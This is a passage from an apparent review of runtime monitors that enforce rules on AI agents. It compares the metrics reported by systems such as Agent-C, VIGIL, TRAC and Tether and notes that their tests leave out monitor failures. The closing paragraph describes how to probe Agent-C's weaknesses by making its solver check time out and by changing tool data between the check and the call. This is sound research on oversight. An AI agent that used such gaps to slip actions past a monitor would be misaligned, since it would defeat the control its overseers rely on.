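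Most comparisons between studies fail because the figures measure different things. Agent-C's 100 percent is the share of tasks without a violation, while *AgentLTL*'s 0.961 is a weighted share of rules. VIGIL's 95.8 percent is the share of violating runs it found, and TRAC's results are F1 scores. Agent-C and VIGIL both use AgentSpec as a baseline, but with different tasks and rules, so it doesn't provide a common basis for comparison. The results for the MonPoly study, CaMeLoT and Tether also measure different things, since they concern recorded attacks, plans and shell commands respectively.

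The tests of these five systems use misbehaving agents, and none measures what gets through when the monitor crashes, loses its state or sends false verdicts. TRAC comes closest, because it replaces perfect labels with a language model's and counts the resulting errors. Earlier sections covered three other systems. Ferrando tested a real fault in AgenticRV by withholding events from its temporal monitor, but used only eight reports. Fatmi injected faults into a gate when testing Faramesh, and a language model attacked Tether as a whole.

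For some faults, the published algorithms indicate what should happen. Agent-C releases a call only after it passes the solver's check, which has a two-minute limit, so a check that times out should lead to a refusal, as in the mandatory-clearance design. The algorithm also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during the check. A tester could test both points in one afternoon by giving the solver a formula it can't solve within the limit and changing an order's owner between the check and the call.
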